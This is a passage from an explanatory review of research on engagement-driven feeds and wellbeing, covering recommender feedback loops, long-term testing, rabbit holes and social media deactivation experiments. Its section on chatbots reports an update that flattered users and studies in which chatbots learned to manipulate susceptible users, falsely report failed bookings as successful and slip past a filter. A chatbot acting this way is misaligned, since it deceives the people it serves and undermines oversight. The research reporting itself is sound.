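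Neither finding shows that the fear makes people use Instagram more. Heavy use could just as easily produce the fear, because someone who looks at Instagram all day sees more parties they weren't invited to. The students were also describing their own motives, which people don't always know. But their answers suggest that people sometimes open the app to stop worrying about what's on it, without expecting to enjoy it.

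Anxiety can bring people back to an app through negative reinforcement, in which people repeat an action because it removes something unpleasant. Suppose a teenager worries that a friend is ignoring her. She opens the app, finds a reply and relaxes. The relief makes her more likely to check the next time she worries, even if the app caused the worry by showing that the friend had read her message. From its records, the company would see only a loyal user who makes many short visits.

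This account of compulsive checking is plausible, but most of the evidence for it comes from surveys in which anxious people report checking more often. A convincing test would make a randomly chosen group of people more anxious and count how often they then opened the app.

Notifications are easier to study, because researchers can switch them off. In a two-week experiment published in 2019, Fitz and colleagues randomly assigned 237 people to different ways of receiving notifications. People who received them in three batches a day reported better moods and felt more in control of their phones than people who received them as usual. Those who received none had few of these benefits and reported more anxiety and fear of missing out.

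This causal evidence about mood suggests that constant interruptions bother people, and that getting no notifications leaves them wondering what they have missed. Turning off every notification may therefore be worse advice than it sounds, at least for the first two weeks.

### Likes as rewards

Another explanation for frequent use is that likes reward people for coming back. Lindström and colleagues tested part of this idea in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (2021), using more than a million posts by over 4,000 people. Their model comes from research on how fast animals work for food. Posting in quick succession takes effort, but every delay means going without likes for longer. In the simplest version of the theory, the cost of leaving a gap of length t between posts is:

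cost = c ÷ t + r × t

Here c reflects the effort of posting quickly and r is the person's average rate of collecting likes. The cost is lowest when the wait between posts, t, equals √(c ÷ r), so someone who collects likes four times as fast should wait half as long.

People's posting broadly fitted the theory. Lindström and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they controlled how many likes 176 people received on an imitation social media site. People posted faster when they received more likes. Instagram's Project Daisy trial couldn't have detected this effect, because users could still see the likes on their own posts.

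The experiment shows that likes cause people to post more often. It doesn't show that they cause more scrolling, which takes up most of people's time on social media, and it has little to do with anxiety. It also supports the comparison between social media and slot machines less than people often suppose. Slot machines are supposed to keep people playing because payouts are unpredictable, whereas this theory depends on the average rate of likes. Uncertain rewards may well make people check more, but testing this would require an experiment that varies the uncertainty while keeping the average the same.

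### Low mood and negative browsing

Anxious or unhappy people may also choose different content. Kelly and Sharot (2024), in *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*, asked people to browse the web freely and then share their browsing history. In the first study, 287 people browsed for 20 minutes a day over five days. In the second, 447 people browsed for 30 minutes on a single day. Software scored how negative the words on each page were.

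People who read more negative pages had more symptoms of poor mental health, but the relationship was weak. The correlations were 0.13 and 0.14, so negative browsing accounted for less than 2% of the differences in symptoms between people. The relationship was about the same for anxiety and depression, social withdrawal, and compulsive behaviour.

Many participants also rated their mood before and after browsing. Those who started in a worse mood read slightly more negative pages, and those who read more negative pages finished in a slightly worse mood, even after the researchers accounted for their starting mood. A bad day could still explain both findings. For example, someone who has just received worrying medical news may look up the illness and become more upset for reasons unrelated to the pages.

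In a third study, Kelly and Sharot had some participants read negative web pages and others neutral ones. The negative pages lowered people's mood, and those who had read them then chose more negative pages when they could browse freely, so the effect runs in both directions. In a fourth study, they gave people cues about how a page was likely to make them feel before they opened it. People changed what they read, and their mood improved.

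That last result suggests that at least some people who read depressing pages wanted to feel better and didn't know which pages would help. If they had read those pages because they wanted to, warning them should have made little difference. However, people who know that researchers are watching may also choose more sensibly than usual.

The experiments provide causal evidence about mood and about what people choose to read. They don't show that low mood makes people read for longer, because the first two studies fixed the browsing time and the later ones looked at which pages people chose. They also didn't test a social media feed. Participants found the pages themselves, so the loop between mood and reading can arise without a recommender system. A recommender could strengthen the loop by learning from each gloomy choice and offering more of the same, or interrupt it by showing something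 cheerful.

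## How feed and user change each other over time

A feed and its users form a feedback loop. The feed affects what people do, the recommender system learns from their behaviour, and the next feed reflects what it learned. Each cycle may change very little, so harm can build up for months before anyone notices it.

Habit alone can make a small change grow. When Allcott and colleagues stopped paying people to use their phones less, about a third of the reduction remained over the next three weeks. Suppose that increases carry over at the same rate, and that a new ranking directly adds 3 minutes a day to someone's use. Over successive three-week periods, the increase grows towards:

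long-run increase = direct increase ÷ (1 − share carried over) = 3 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 4.5 minutes

Retraining can add to this effect. If the data from each extra minute helped the system keep the person on the feed for another third of a minute in the next period, the total share carried over would be two thirds and the increase would reach 9 minutes. The one-third figure for retraining is invented, but any positive share makes the long-run effect larger than the effect seen in the first few weeks.

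Few people would notice their daily use rising by nine minutes over several months, because it varies by more than that from day to day. They also can't observe how they would have slept or felt without the feed. A/B tests don't solve the problem, because they usually compare a new version with the current one. If three years of earlier changes have made everyone sleep a little worse, both groups sleep worse and the test shows no difference.

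A company can detect accumulated effects with a holdout, a random group of users that it leaves on an old version for a long time. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, describes teams that judge their own work with holdouts lasting 6 to 12 months. They typically measure posts seen, daily users and content quality, so even these long tests would not detect lost sleep.

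### The sleep-reminder experiment

A Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users ran a campaign to get people to bed earlier, but they stayed up later. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analysed the campaign, which ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly videos, mostly under thirty seconds long, telling viewers it was late and time to sleep.

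The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a fixed bonus to the engagement score of the reminder videos for these users, which made a reminder more likely to appear but didn't guarantee it. The bonus stopped once a user had received one reminder. A typical user of the app gets about 400 videos a day, so the campaign directly changed at most one of them.

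Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the campaign group with 100,000 from the comparison group. About 18.5% of the campaign group saw a reminder, as did 2.3% of the comparison group, because the ordinary ranking could still show them one. They therefore report both the average effect on the whole campaign group and an estimate for the people who saw a reminder only because of the campaign.

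| During the campaign week | Whole campaign group | People the campaign reached |
|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +92.85% |
| Total use of the app | +2.18% | +13.51% |
| Time playing videos | +2.71% | +16.77% |
| Time watching live streams | No measurable change | No measurable change |

The typical user spends 1.8 hours a day on the app, so a 2.18% increase is a little over two minutes a day. After the campaign ended, total use stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks before the difference faded. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week, when Luo and colleagues stopped measuring.

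Two checks support the result. People who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. that week used it equally in both groups, as expected, since the bonus never applied to them. Live streams, which the campaign's ranking change didn't cover, showed no effect either.

The statistics for the campaign week treat each person's eight days as separate observations, which overstates their precision because a heavy user on Monday is usually a heavy user on Tuesday. In the worst case, the true margin of error is 2.8 times the reported one (the square root of eight). Even then, the increase in total use would be more than four standard errors from zero, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

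### What the recommender may have learned

Luo and colleagues think that the campaign exposed user interests the recommender system had missed, an effect they call forced exploration. Suppose the system wrongly estimates that a woman has little interest in celebrities. It rarely shows her celebrity videos, so it collects little evidence that could correct the estimate. Then the campaign shows her a reminder in which a singer tells her to go to bed. She watches it, and the system records her interest and starts to offer her more entertainment.

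The evidence comes from what the platform recommended after the campaign. Over the next eight weeks, games took up a 3.9% larger share of the campaign group's recommendations than of the comparison group's, and anime a 2.5% larger share. The shares for books and cars were 2.4% and 1.8% smaller. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign tended to gain the most. People also became more likely to watch what the app recommended in almost every category, which suggests that the system had become better at choosing individual videos.

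Luo and colleagues found evidence against a rival explanation, in which the celebrities advertised their kind of entertainment, users' tastes changed, and the system merely followed. If that were so, people should have become especially likely to watch recommended videos related to celebrities, but the researchers found no such pattern. They concede that the reminders may have made people fonder of the app as a whole, though the lack of any effect on live streams counts against this.

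The changes in recommendations were small, which is a reason to doubt that learning explains everything. Celebrity videos made up about 2% of recommendations, and that share grew by only 0.6% in relative terms over the following eight weeks. At 400 videos a day, the average person in the campaign group would see one extra celebrity video every three weeks. Even if all the extra videos went to the people the campaign reached, they would have received one every three or four days. A change that small seems unlikely to produce much extra late-night use by itself, so most of the effect would have to come from better choices within categories.

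Late nights could also explain the new mix of videos. People may watch more games and anime at 3 a.m. than at noon. If the reminders kept some users awake for a few nights and their bedtimes stayed later, their recommendations would shift towards what people watch late at night, even if the system had learned nothing new about them. Comparing recommendations made at the same hour would help separate the two explanations. Luo and colleagues couldn't inspect the system's internal estimates of users' tastes, which would be the most direct evidence.

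They also expected the largest changes among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the system had the most left to learn about them. The estimates fit this prediction, but the differences between groups aren't statistically significant.

The experiment did not measure welfare. Luo and colleagues describe the outcome both as a better match between users and content and as a failure of a campaign meant to protect users, and their data are compatible with either. Some of the extra viewers may have been night-shift workers who enjoyed watching. But the platform had introduced the campaign partly out of concern about lost sleep, and the result would have counted as an improvement by its usual measure of success.

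### Short tests and slow effects

A one-week test would have detected the higher use in this experiment, but it couldn't have shown that it would last for weeks after the campaign. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Large platforms run tens of thousands of experiments a year, typically lasting between three days and three months. They want to know how a change will affect use over six months or more, but they usually have to guess from the first week or two.

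The guess is often too small. At the workshop, participants said that the effect of a ranking change on a social network's daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches its final size at a steady proportional rate, the share visible after t days is:

share = 1 − 0.5^(t ÷ 30)

A one-week test then captures about 15% of the final effect and a two-week test about 28%. After three months, an eighth of the effect has yet to appear. Other effects shrink with time. When Pinterest added notification badges to its app, daily users rose by 7% at first but by only 2.5% in the long run, as the novelty wore off.

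Effects reverse direction much less often. Netflix compared results at two weeks and two months in 200 of its tests and found it would have made the same decision in 95% of them. Microsoft looked for cases in which a statistically significant gain had become a significant loss, or the reverse, and found none. Participants thought published accounts exaggerate how often reversals happen, because reversals make better stories.

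The exceptions are concentrated in tests that change the quality of what people see, which makes them especially relevant to wellbeing:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed several quality measures from its ranking | Posts seen rose by about 0.4% after a month | Activity was lower after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Viewing time fell by 0.5% after three weeks | Viewing time was higher after three months |
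| Facebook sent people only the most relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher after a year |

In the first case, the largest early gains came when Facebook stopped penalising clickbait and pages full of advertisements. A manager who looked at the results after a month would have concluded that the protections against clickbait were reducing activity. After two years, it was clear that they helped keep people active.

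One way to get such a reversal is for a change to attract casual users while slowly driving away loyal ones. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) proves that an A/B test can then show better retention even though the change permanently harms it. Suppose that 1,000 casual and 1,000 loyal users join an app each month, and that a new ranking changes how many of each come back the next month:

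| | Old ranking | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Casual users who return each month | 50% | 70% |
| Loyal users who return each month | 95% | 94% |
| All users who return in the first month | 90.9% | 91.8% |
| Number of users in the long run | 22,000 | 20,000 |

In the long run, the size of each group equals its monthly newcomers divided by the share who leave each month. Loyal users fall from 1,000 ÷ 0.05 = 20,000 to 1,000 ÷ 0.06 = 16,667, a loss of 3,333 that outweighs the gain of 1,333 casual users. With these invented figures, the total stays above its old level for seven months, so even a six-month test would make the new ranking look like a success.

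These cases suggest that some harm comes from a faulty metric that a patient company could correct in its own interest. But a longer test helps users only if the harm eventually makes them use the product less. People who stay out of habit, or because all their friends are there, can get steadily worse off without any retention test showing a loss.

Surveys could fill that gap, but Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes seldom affect satisfaction or wellbeing enough for a typical experiment to measure. Ranking changes do alter how often people report particular experiences, such as harassment. The effects on wellbeing may be close to zero, or they may appear too slowly for these experiments to detect.

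### Does a feed gain by making people predictable?

Stuart Russell claims that a system designed to maximise clicks learns to change its users as well as learning about them. His main example is politics. He argues that people with extreme views are more predictable in what they click, so the system can get more clicks by making people more extreme.

Whether it has such a reason depends on how far ahead the system looks. Reinforcement learning is a method by which software learns from trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. A recommender system trained in this way maximises a sum such as:

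total reward = r₀ + γ × r₁ + γ² × r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the engagement from the current recommendation, r₁ is the engagement from the next one, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future engagement counts. If γ is zero, the system gains nothing by changing users, because the benefits come later. If γ is close to 1, it can gain by giving up a click today for several clicks next week.

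Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated this with a program that recommends 30 political articles to each user. One simulated user at first clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. Showing this user only left-wing articles yields 12 clicks on average. But Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that articles from the opposing side harden people's views, up to a limit at which they click on 75% of articles from their own side. If eight right-wing articles were enough to reach that limit, the program would average 0.8 clicks from those and 16.5 from the other 22, or 17.3 in total.

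The program learned to do this by first identifying which side a user was on, then showing mostly articles from the other side, and spending the second half of the session on articles the now more partisan user liked. It did this to left-wing and right-wing users but not to the centrist, because nothing it showed could change that user's habits. But a much cruder program earned similar rewards by recommending at random for ten articles and then sticking with whichever source had done best, so manipulation was hardly necessary for success in this simulation.

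A system may learn to change people even when its designers intend it to optimise only for immediate results. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had programs play a game in which one option gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round. A program trained only on the current round should always take the half point, and ordinary programs mostly did. They then trained many programs side by side and repeatedly replaced the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the best. Under this selection, programs often gave up the half point for a better score later, even though the scoring had not changed.

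Krueger and colleagues found something similar on a simulated news site. They assumed that showing someone an article makes them more interested in similar ones, so interests drifted under any recommender. With selection, interests drifted faster and further. Large platforms also select among versions of their software, using A/B tests that measure engagement over weeks. By analogy, a platform could come to favour versions that change people even if each model predicts only the next click, though Krueger and colleagues didn't study A/B tests.

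Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to detect changes in users' preferences before a company releases a system. They trained a model on past behaviour to forecast how people's preferences would develop under a new recommender, and compared this with the forecast for a feed of random items. In their simulation, a recommender that planned ahead pushed everyone's preferences towards the same point, and one that didn't plan ahead did so less strongly. A third recommender, which they penalised for changing preferences, still produced engagement.

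All three studies used simulated users, and two assumed that recommendations change people in a particular way. They show that the incentive exists under those assumptions, but they can't show how strongly it operates on YouTube or TikTok. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

Facebook has experimented with reinforcement learning for deciding which notifications to send, and researchers at YouTube have published work on using it for recommendations. But *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* argues that current systems probably don't gain much by changing users, because changing someone's tastes is difficult and the benefit would probably be small compared with showing them what they already like. It also points out that introducing someone to a new YouTube channel makes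 their next clicks easier to predict without changing what they want.

The sleep-reminder experiment doesn't settle this, because its results fit a system that discovered existing tastes at least as well as one that created new ones. A better test would randomly assign people to a recommender that plans ahead or one that doesn't, then months later offer both groups the same choices outside the app. If the group with the planning recommender chose differently, and more predictably, that would directly support Russell's claim.

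### Rabbit holes

A rabbit hole is a feed that narrows onto one theme, often an increasingly extreme one. The European Commission has cited this risk in its cases against TikTok and Meta. A system could narrow a feed without planning ahead, simply by repeating whatever held someone's attention.

Researchers can audit a platform by setting up accounts and recording what it shows them. For its 2023 report *Driven into Darkness*, Amnesty International used automated TikTok accounts that posed as 13-year-olds and showed an interest in mental health. After five or six hours, almost half the videos they received were about mental health and potentially harmful, about ten times as many as accounts with no such interest received.

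Audits that use automated accounts are good evidence of how the system responds to a given pattern of behaviour. But an automated account keeps watching sad videos because it is programmed to, while a real teenager may get bored, laugh at something else or put the phone down. These audits can therefore show that a sequence of recommendations is possible, but not how many people encounter it.

Studies of real users on YouTube have found fewer rabbit holes, at least in politics. In 2023, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues reported that, among 1,181 Americans whose browsing they studied in 2020, most views of extremist channels came from a small group who were already resentful about race or gender. These people usually subscribed to such channels or followed links from other sites. YouTube rarely recommended extremist videos to people who were watching something else.

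In a 2024 study, Hosseinmardi and colleagues separated choice from recommendation more directly. They had automated accounts copy the viewing histories of real people. Some accounts then kept copying what the person watched, while others followed YouTube's recommendations. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations saw less partisan content than those that kept copying the person, and the difference was greatest for heavy viewers of partisan videos. If an account switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos.

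These results make it unlikely that YouTube's recommendations were pushing most people towards extremism in those years. But YouTube had changed its system in 2019 to recommend less borderline content, so earlier users may have had a different experience. Findings about political videos on YouTube are also a poor guide to videos about self-harm on TikTok, where the next video starts playing as soon as the user swipes.

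Personalisation can narrow what people consume without leading them to extreme content. In a Spotify experiment that Holtz and colleagues described in 2020, personalised podcast recommendations increased listening by about 29% and reduced the variety of each person's listening by about 12%. This narrowing may be an improvement for someone who discovers a love of history podcasts.

Even when users' own choices explain what they see, the outcome isn't necessarily good for them. Instagram's staff recognised this when they warned that users who sought out eating-disorder content would get more of it. The YouTube studies are strong evidence against recommendations turning ordinary viewers into extremists, but they provide much less evidence about people who are already vulnerable. A feed could harm those people by giving them exactly what they look for.

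### Chatbots trained on approval

Chatbots have no feed to rank, but companies can train them on users' reactions in much the same way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a chatbot's answers, a model learns to predict those ratings, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that the model rates highly. Approval replaces clicks as the proxy, and a user may approve of an answer because it is correct or because it agrees with them.

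On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. Small A/B tests had suggested that people liked the new version. Some expert testers found its behaviour slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

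The case resembles Facebook's experience with clickbait, except that the problem was obvious within days. Users posted screenshots of the chatbot's absurd praise, and its developer responded. If the chatbot had become only slightly more agreeable, it might have attracted no complaints and stayed in use for years.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users who wanted things like emotional support or help with a booking. Some chatbots learned to encourage harmful behaviour, including drug use, when the user seemed to want encouragement. Others claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, a chatbot could learn to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else.

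That last result is worrying because a company that checked a random sample of conversations might see almost nothing wrong. Williams and colleagues also tried using a second model to filter manipulation out of the training data. This sometimes helped, but at other times the chatbot learned subtler manipulation that the filter missed. As in the feed simulations, the researchers decided how users would respond, so the results show what such training can produce but not how often real products produce it.

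In 2025, Cheng and colleagues reported two experiments in which about 1,600 participants discussed personal conflicts with a chatbot or read its replies. Those who got flattering replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies more highly and were more willing to use the chatbot again. Optimising for approval or return visits would therefore have favoured the flattering version, despite its effect on how people handled their conflicts.

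It is harder to establish whether companies tune chatbots for continued use. Sigerson and colleagues note that a company may face the same problem with a chatbot as with a feed, since it has to predict from a week of data how a change to the model will affect daily users in six months. They don't report what any chatbot company does about it. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it does not judge ChatGPT by time spent but does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly.

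That policy removes one incentive to prolong conversations. So does a flat subscription, because each extra message uses computing power without earning the company anything. Companies that charge by use have the opposite incentive. Shirali gives the example of a therapy chatbot that could keep people talking by validating their feelings while delaying their progress. But return visits are also a form of engagement, and counting them doesn't show whether someone finds a chatbot useful or no longer trusts their own judgement without it.

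Denton, Davani and colleagues argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) that current training neglects this kind of slow effect. They work at Google, and their paper reviews earlier research without presenting new data. Some of the studies they cite found that AI companions reduced loneliness, especially for people who already had friends, while others linked sustained use to dependence and withdrawal. They also describe a year-long study in which cancer specialists became more productive when they started using AI but gradually lost expertise. A rating at the end of each conversation would have reflected the higher productivity but not the loss of skill.

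## How large the harm to wellbeing is

In the largest experiments, people who leave Facebook or Instagram for several weeks feel better by 0.04 to 0.09 standard deviations on average. Researchers disagree about what these small effects imply. Some think a change of this size means millions more people with depression, or that experiments on adults miss most of the harm to teenagers. Others doubt that such small effects explain much of the decline in young people's mental health.

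### Paying people to leave

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the US midterm elections of November 2018. They recruited 2,743 users through advertisements on Facebook and asked each how much money they would want for leaving. They randomly assigned the 61% who asked for less than $102 either to be paid $102 for leaving or to carry on as usual. More than 90% of those paid to leave stayed off Facebook as agreed, and under 2% of participants missed the final survey.

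People who left Facebook gained an hour a day. They reported spending more time offline, both with friends and family and watching television alone. Their wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations on an index that included happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety. Several weeks after the experiment ended, they were still using the Facebook app 22% less than the comparison group.

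*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, run before the 2020 presidential election. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay away for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay away for only the first week. Everyone therefore knew they were in a study about deactivation, and the results measure the effect of five extra weeks away. Eight of the 27 authors were Meta researchers (Reason, 2025), but the independent academics had the final say on the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

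The surveys asked how much of the time people had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. An index of the three answers improved by 0.060 SD for people who left Facebook and by 0.041 SD for people who left Instagram. This is roughly as if 4% of people had moved up one step on the five-step scale, for example from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". The Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result is weaker because it no longer met the researchers' threshold once they allowed for the 61 outcomes they tested.

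For comparison, psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve wellbeing by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. Leaving Facebook had 22% of that effect, and leaving Instagram had 15%. A widely read post on X called the results "shocking", while Reason concluded that the study had found little evidence of harm. According to court documents, an unpublished one-week trial that Meta ran in 2020 also found that people felt better without Facebook.

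Tracking software on some participants' phones showed that those who left Instagram spent all of the freed time on other apps, while those who left Facebook spent about three quarters of it that way. The Instagram result therefore compares Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and the other apps that replaced it. If every feed harmed people equally, swapping one for another would have no effect. Leaving also cut Instagram use by only 20 minutes a day, while the comparison group spent 126 minutes a day on social media apps in total.

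Some people may have benefited more than others. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved mood by 0.111 SD, and the estimate for every other group was less than half as large. For Facebook, the benefit was larger among people over 35. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons, so the differences still need to be confirmed. Heavier users didn't benefit significantly more than lighter ones, which is a little surprising if the harm grows with use.

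Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study. People who love Facebook probably turned down the offer of $25 a week to leave it, which would make leaving look better than it is for the average user. People who struggle to stop using it may also have refused, and they might have gained the most from leaving, which would bias the result in the other direction.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

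Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to other colleges in stages before admitting the general public in September 2006. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, matched its arrival dates at 775 colleges with a national survey of students' health. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change at colleges that got Facebook − change at other colleges over the same period

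Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that changed for all students alike, such as a worsening job market. In almost 360,000 survey responses, Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.065. The researchers estimate that the share of students with depression rose by 2 percentage points, from 25%. The effect on the index was about 22% of the effect of losing a job.

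The harm was greatest among students with more reason to feel left out, such as those who lived off campus or didn't belong to a fraternity or sorority. Facebook also changed what students believed about their peers' drinking. Both findings fit an explanation based on social comparison.

The method assumes that, without Facebook, mental health would have followed parallel trends at colleges that got it early and colleges that got it late. This may not hold, because Harvard is not a typical college. The estimate was 0.137 SD with few adjustments. It fell to 0.085 SD when the researchers compared each college with itself, and to 0.077 SD when they allowed groups of colleges to have different trends. However, they found no sign that mental health was already diverging before Facebook arrived, which supports their interpretation.

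The blog post *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that the service at the time had profiles and friend lists but no content feed or general photo sharing. If the estimate is right, Facebook harmed students before it had a feed to rank, which makes the study weak evidence against engagement ranking.

Braghieri and colleagues also calculate that Facebook could account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students between 2000 and 2019. This assumes that the effect stayed the same for 15 years and did not build up with exposure. The second assumption is doubtful because, in their own results, the harm grew with length of exposure, over periods of up to two and a half years.

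### Blocking the internet on phones

Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, tested a broader restriction than removing a single platform. They asked 467 people, with an average age of 32, to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones but allowed calls and text messages (McCombs School of Business, *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*). One group used the block for the first two weeks and the other for the next two. Everyone could still go online on a computer.

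The block improved mental health, wellbeing and sustained attention. KQED's *Here's How a Small Break From Your Smartphone Can Boost Your Mood* reports that 91% of people felt better afterwards, but in the study 91% is the share who improved on at least one of those three outcomes. If each outcome had an independent 50% chance of improving, 87.5% of people (1 − 0.5³) would improve on at least one. The evidence that the block worked comes from the comparison between the two groups, and the 91% adds very little to it.

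The journalist Pamela Ferdinand notes two other limits. People who kept to the block for at least 10 days already had better mental health than the other participants before the study began, and everyone knew that the study was about smartphones, which may have affected their behaviour. The block also removed email, news and games along with social media, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from losing social media.

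### Why the meta-analyses disagree

Researchers have also pooled smaller trials of cutting down on or quitting social media. Ferguson combined 27 studies in 2024 and found an average improvement of 0.09 SD, but the margin of error included zero. May, Malouff and Meynadier (2025), in *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms*, combined 10 trials and found that depression fell by 0.25 SD (between 0.10 and 0.41). PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* describes a third meta-analysis, by Lemahieu and colleagues, which found no significant effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction.

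The analyses disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. May and colleagues looked only at depression, while Lemahieu and colleagues looked at mood and life satisfaction. The length of the break may also matter. *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments* splits Ferguson's figures by duration and finds that people felt worse after a single day off (−0.18 SD), about the same after a week (0.02) and better after several weeks (0.20). The first-day drop may well reflect irritability from missing their phones. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues re-analysed the same data in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits* and also argued that length matters. But Lemahieu and colleagues found that duration made no difference, so the question isn't settled.

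People who agree on the numbers can still disagree about what they mean. Burnell, Meter and Andrade led a 2025 meta-analysis of 32 trials with 5,544 participants, in which cutting down on social media improved depression by 0.19 SD, anxiety by 0.28 SD and wellbeing by 0.22 SD. The researchers call this "only weak support" for restricting social media. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, is the best-known advocate of keeping children off social media. In *Social media is harming adolescents* (2026), he and Rausch cite the same figures as strong evidence of harm.

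These averages are two to seven times as large as the effects in the big deactivation experiments. Small trials may exaggerate. The 32 trials had an average of 173 participants, and with two equal groups the smallest result that counts as statistically significant is roughly:

1.96 × √(1/86.5 + 1/86.5) = 0.30 SD

If the true effect were 0.06 SD, a trial this size would reach significance only if chance made the effect look at least five times as large. If journals prefer significant results, the published average will be too high. May and colleagues adjusted for this bias and still found an effect of 0.25 SD, but such adjustments are unreliable with only 10 trials.

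The small trials also tested different things. Many had people cut back on all social media. One recruited 220 young Americans who were already distressed and limited half of them to an hour a day. These participants may have had more to gain than the average adult who switches from Instagram to TikTok.

### What a small average means for a billion people

Suppose that distress follows a bell curve, that 10% of people score above the cut-off for a clinical problem, and that social media raises everyone's distress by d standard deviations. The cut-off is 1.28 SD above the original average, so the new share above it is:

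share = 1 − Φ(1.28 − d)

Here Φ(x) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below x.

| Rise in average distress (SD) | Share above the cut-off | Extra people per billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 0 |
| 0.02 | 10.4% | 4 million |
| 0.05 | 10.9% | 9 million |
| 0.10 | 11.9% | 19 million |
| 0.22 | 14.4% | 44 million |

A rise of 0.05 SD lies between the Facebook and Instagram estimates. Nine million people is about the population of Switzerland.

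The calculation assumes that the effect is causal, that a billion users would respond like the few Americans who joined an experiment, and that joining a platform has exactly the reverse effect of leaving it. The result also depends on who is harmed. If the whole effect fell on people in excellent mental health, it might push nobody across the cut-off. If it fell on a random tenth of users, who each got worse by 0.5 SD, about 12 million would cross the cut-off instead of 9 million. If it fell mainly on people who were already close to the cut-off, the number could be higher still.

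Counting the people who cross the cut-off can also be misleading. If everyone's distress rises by the same amount, the 9 million people who cross it have each got worse by only 0.05 SD, a fraction of a point on the 27-point depression scale. They were already just below the cut-off, so the count does not represent 9 million healthy people becoming ill.

Many other things shift average wellbeing this much. In the 2020 experiment, the comparison group's mood was 0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations worse around the election than before or after it, a larger change than leaving Facebook produced. However, people keep using Facebook long after an election ends.

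The formula also applies to benefits. If a platform reduced distress by 0.05 SD, about 8 million fewer people per billion would exceed the cut-off. Most platforms probably cause both harm and benefit, and the experiments measure only the net effect.

### What people lose when they leave

In the 2018 experiment, people who left Facebook knew less about the news by 0.19 SD, twice the size of the improvement in their wellbeing. Their views on political issues also became less polarised, by 0.16 SD. About 80% agreed that the break had been good for them, but those who left were also more likely than the comparison group to think people would miss Facebook if they used it less.

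Participants also valued Facebook highly, asking for an average of $180 to leave it for four weeks (the median was $100). Across 172 million American users, the average implies a benefit of $31 billion every four weeks. After a month away, participants asked for up to 14% less to stay off for another four weeks, perhaps because they had lost the habit or enjoyed life without Facebook more than they expected. Even with a 14% reduction, the implied benefit is about $27 billion.

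People's answers about money suggest that they value Facebook highly, even though their answers about mood suggest that it makes them slightly unhappier. Both could be true, since a grandmother might accept a little more anxiety in return for photographs of her grandchildren, and a survey about happiness and depression wouldn't record her reason. People might also ask a high price to give up Facebook out of habit, or because they don't want to leave while all their friends stay, as was the case for many of the students that Bursztyn and colleagues studied. Allcott and colleagues left open which kind of answer should count for more.

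### The dispute over teenagers

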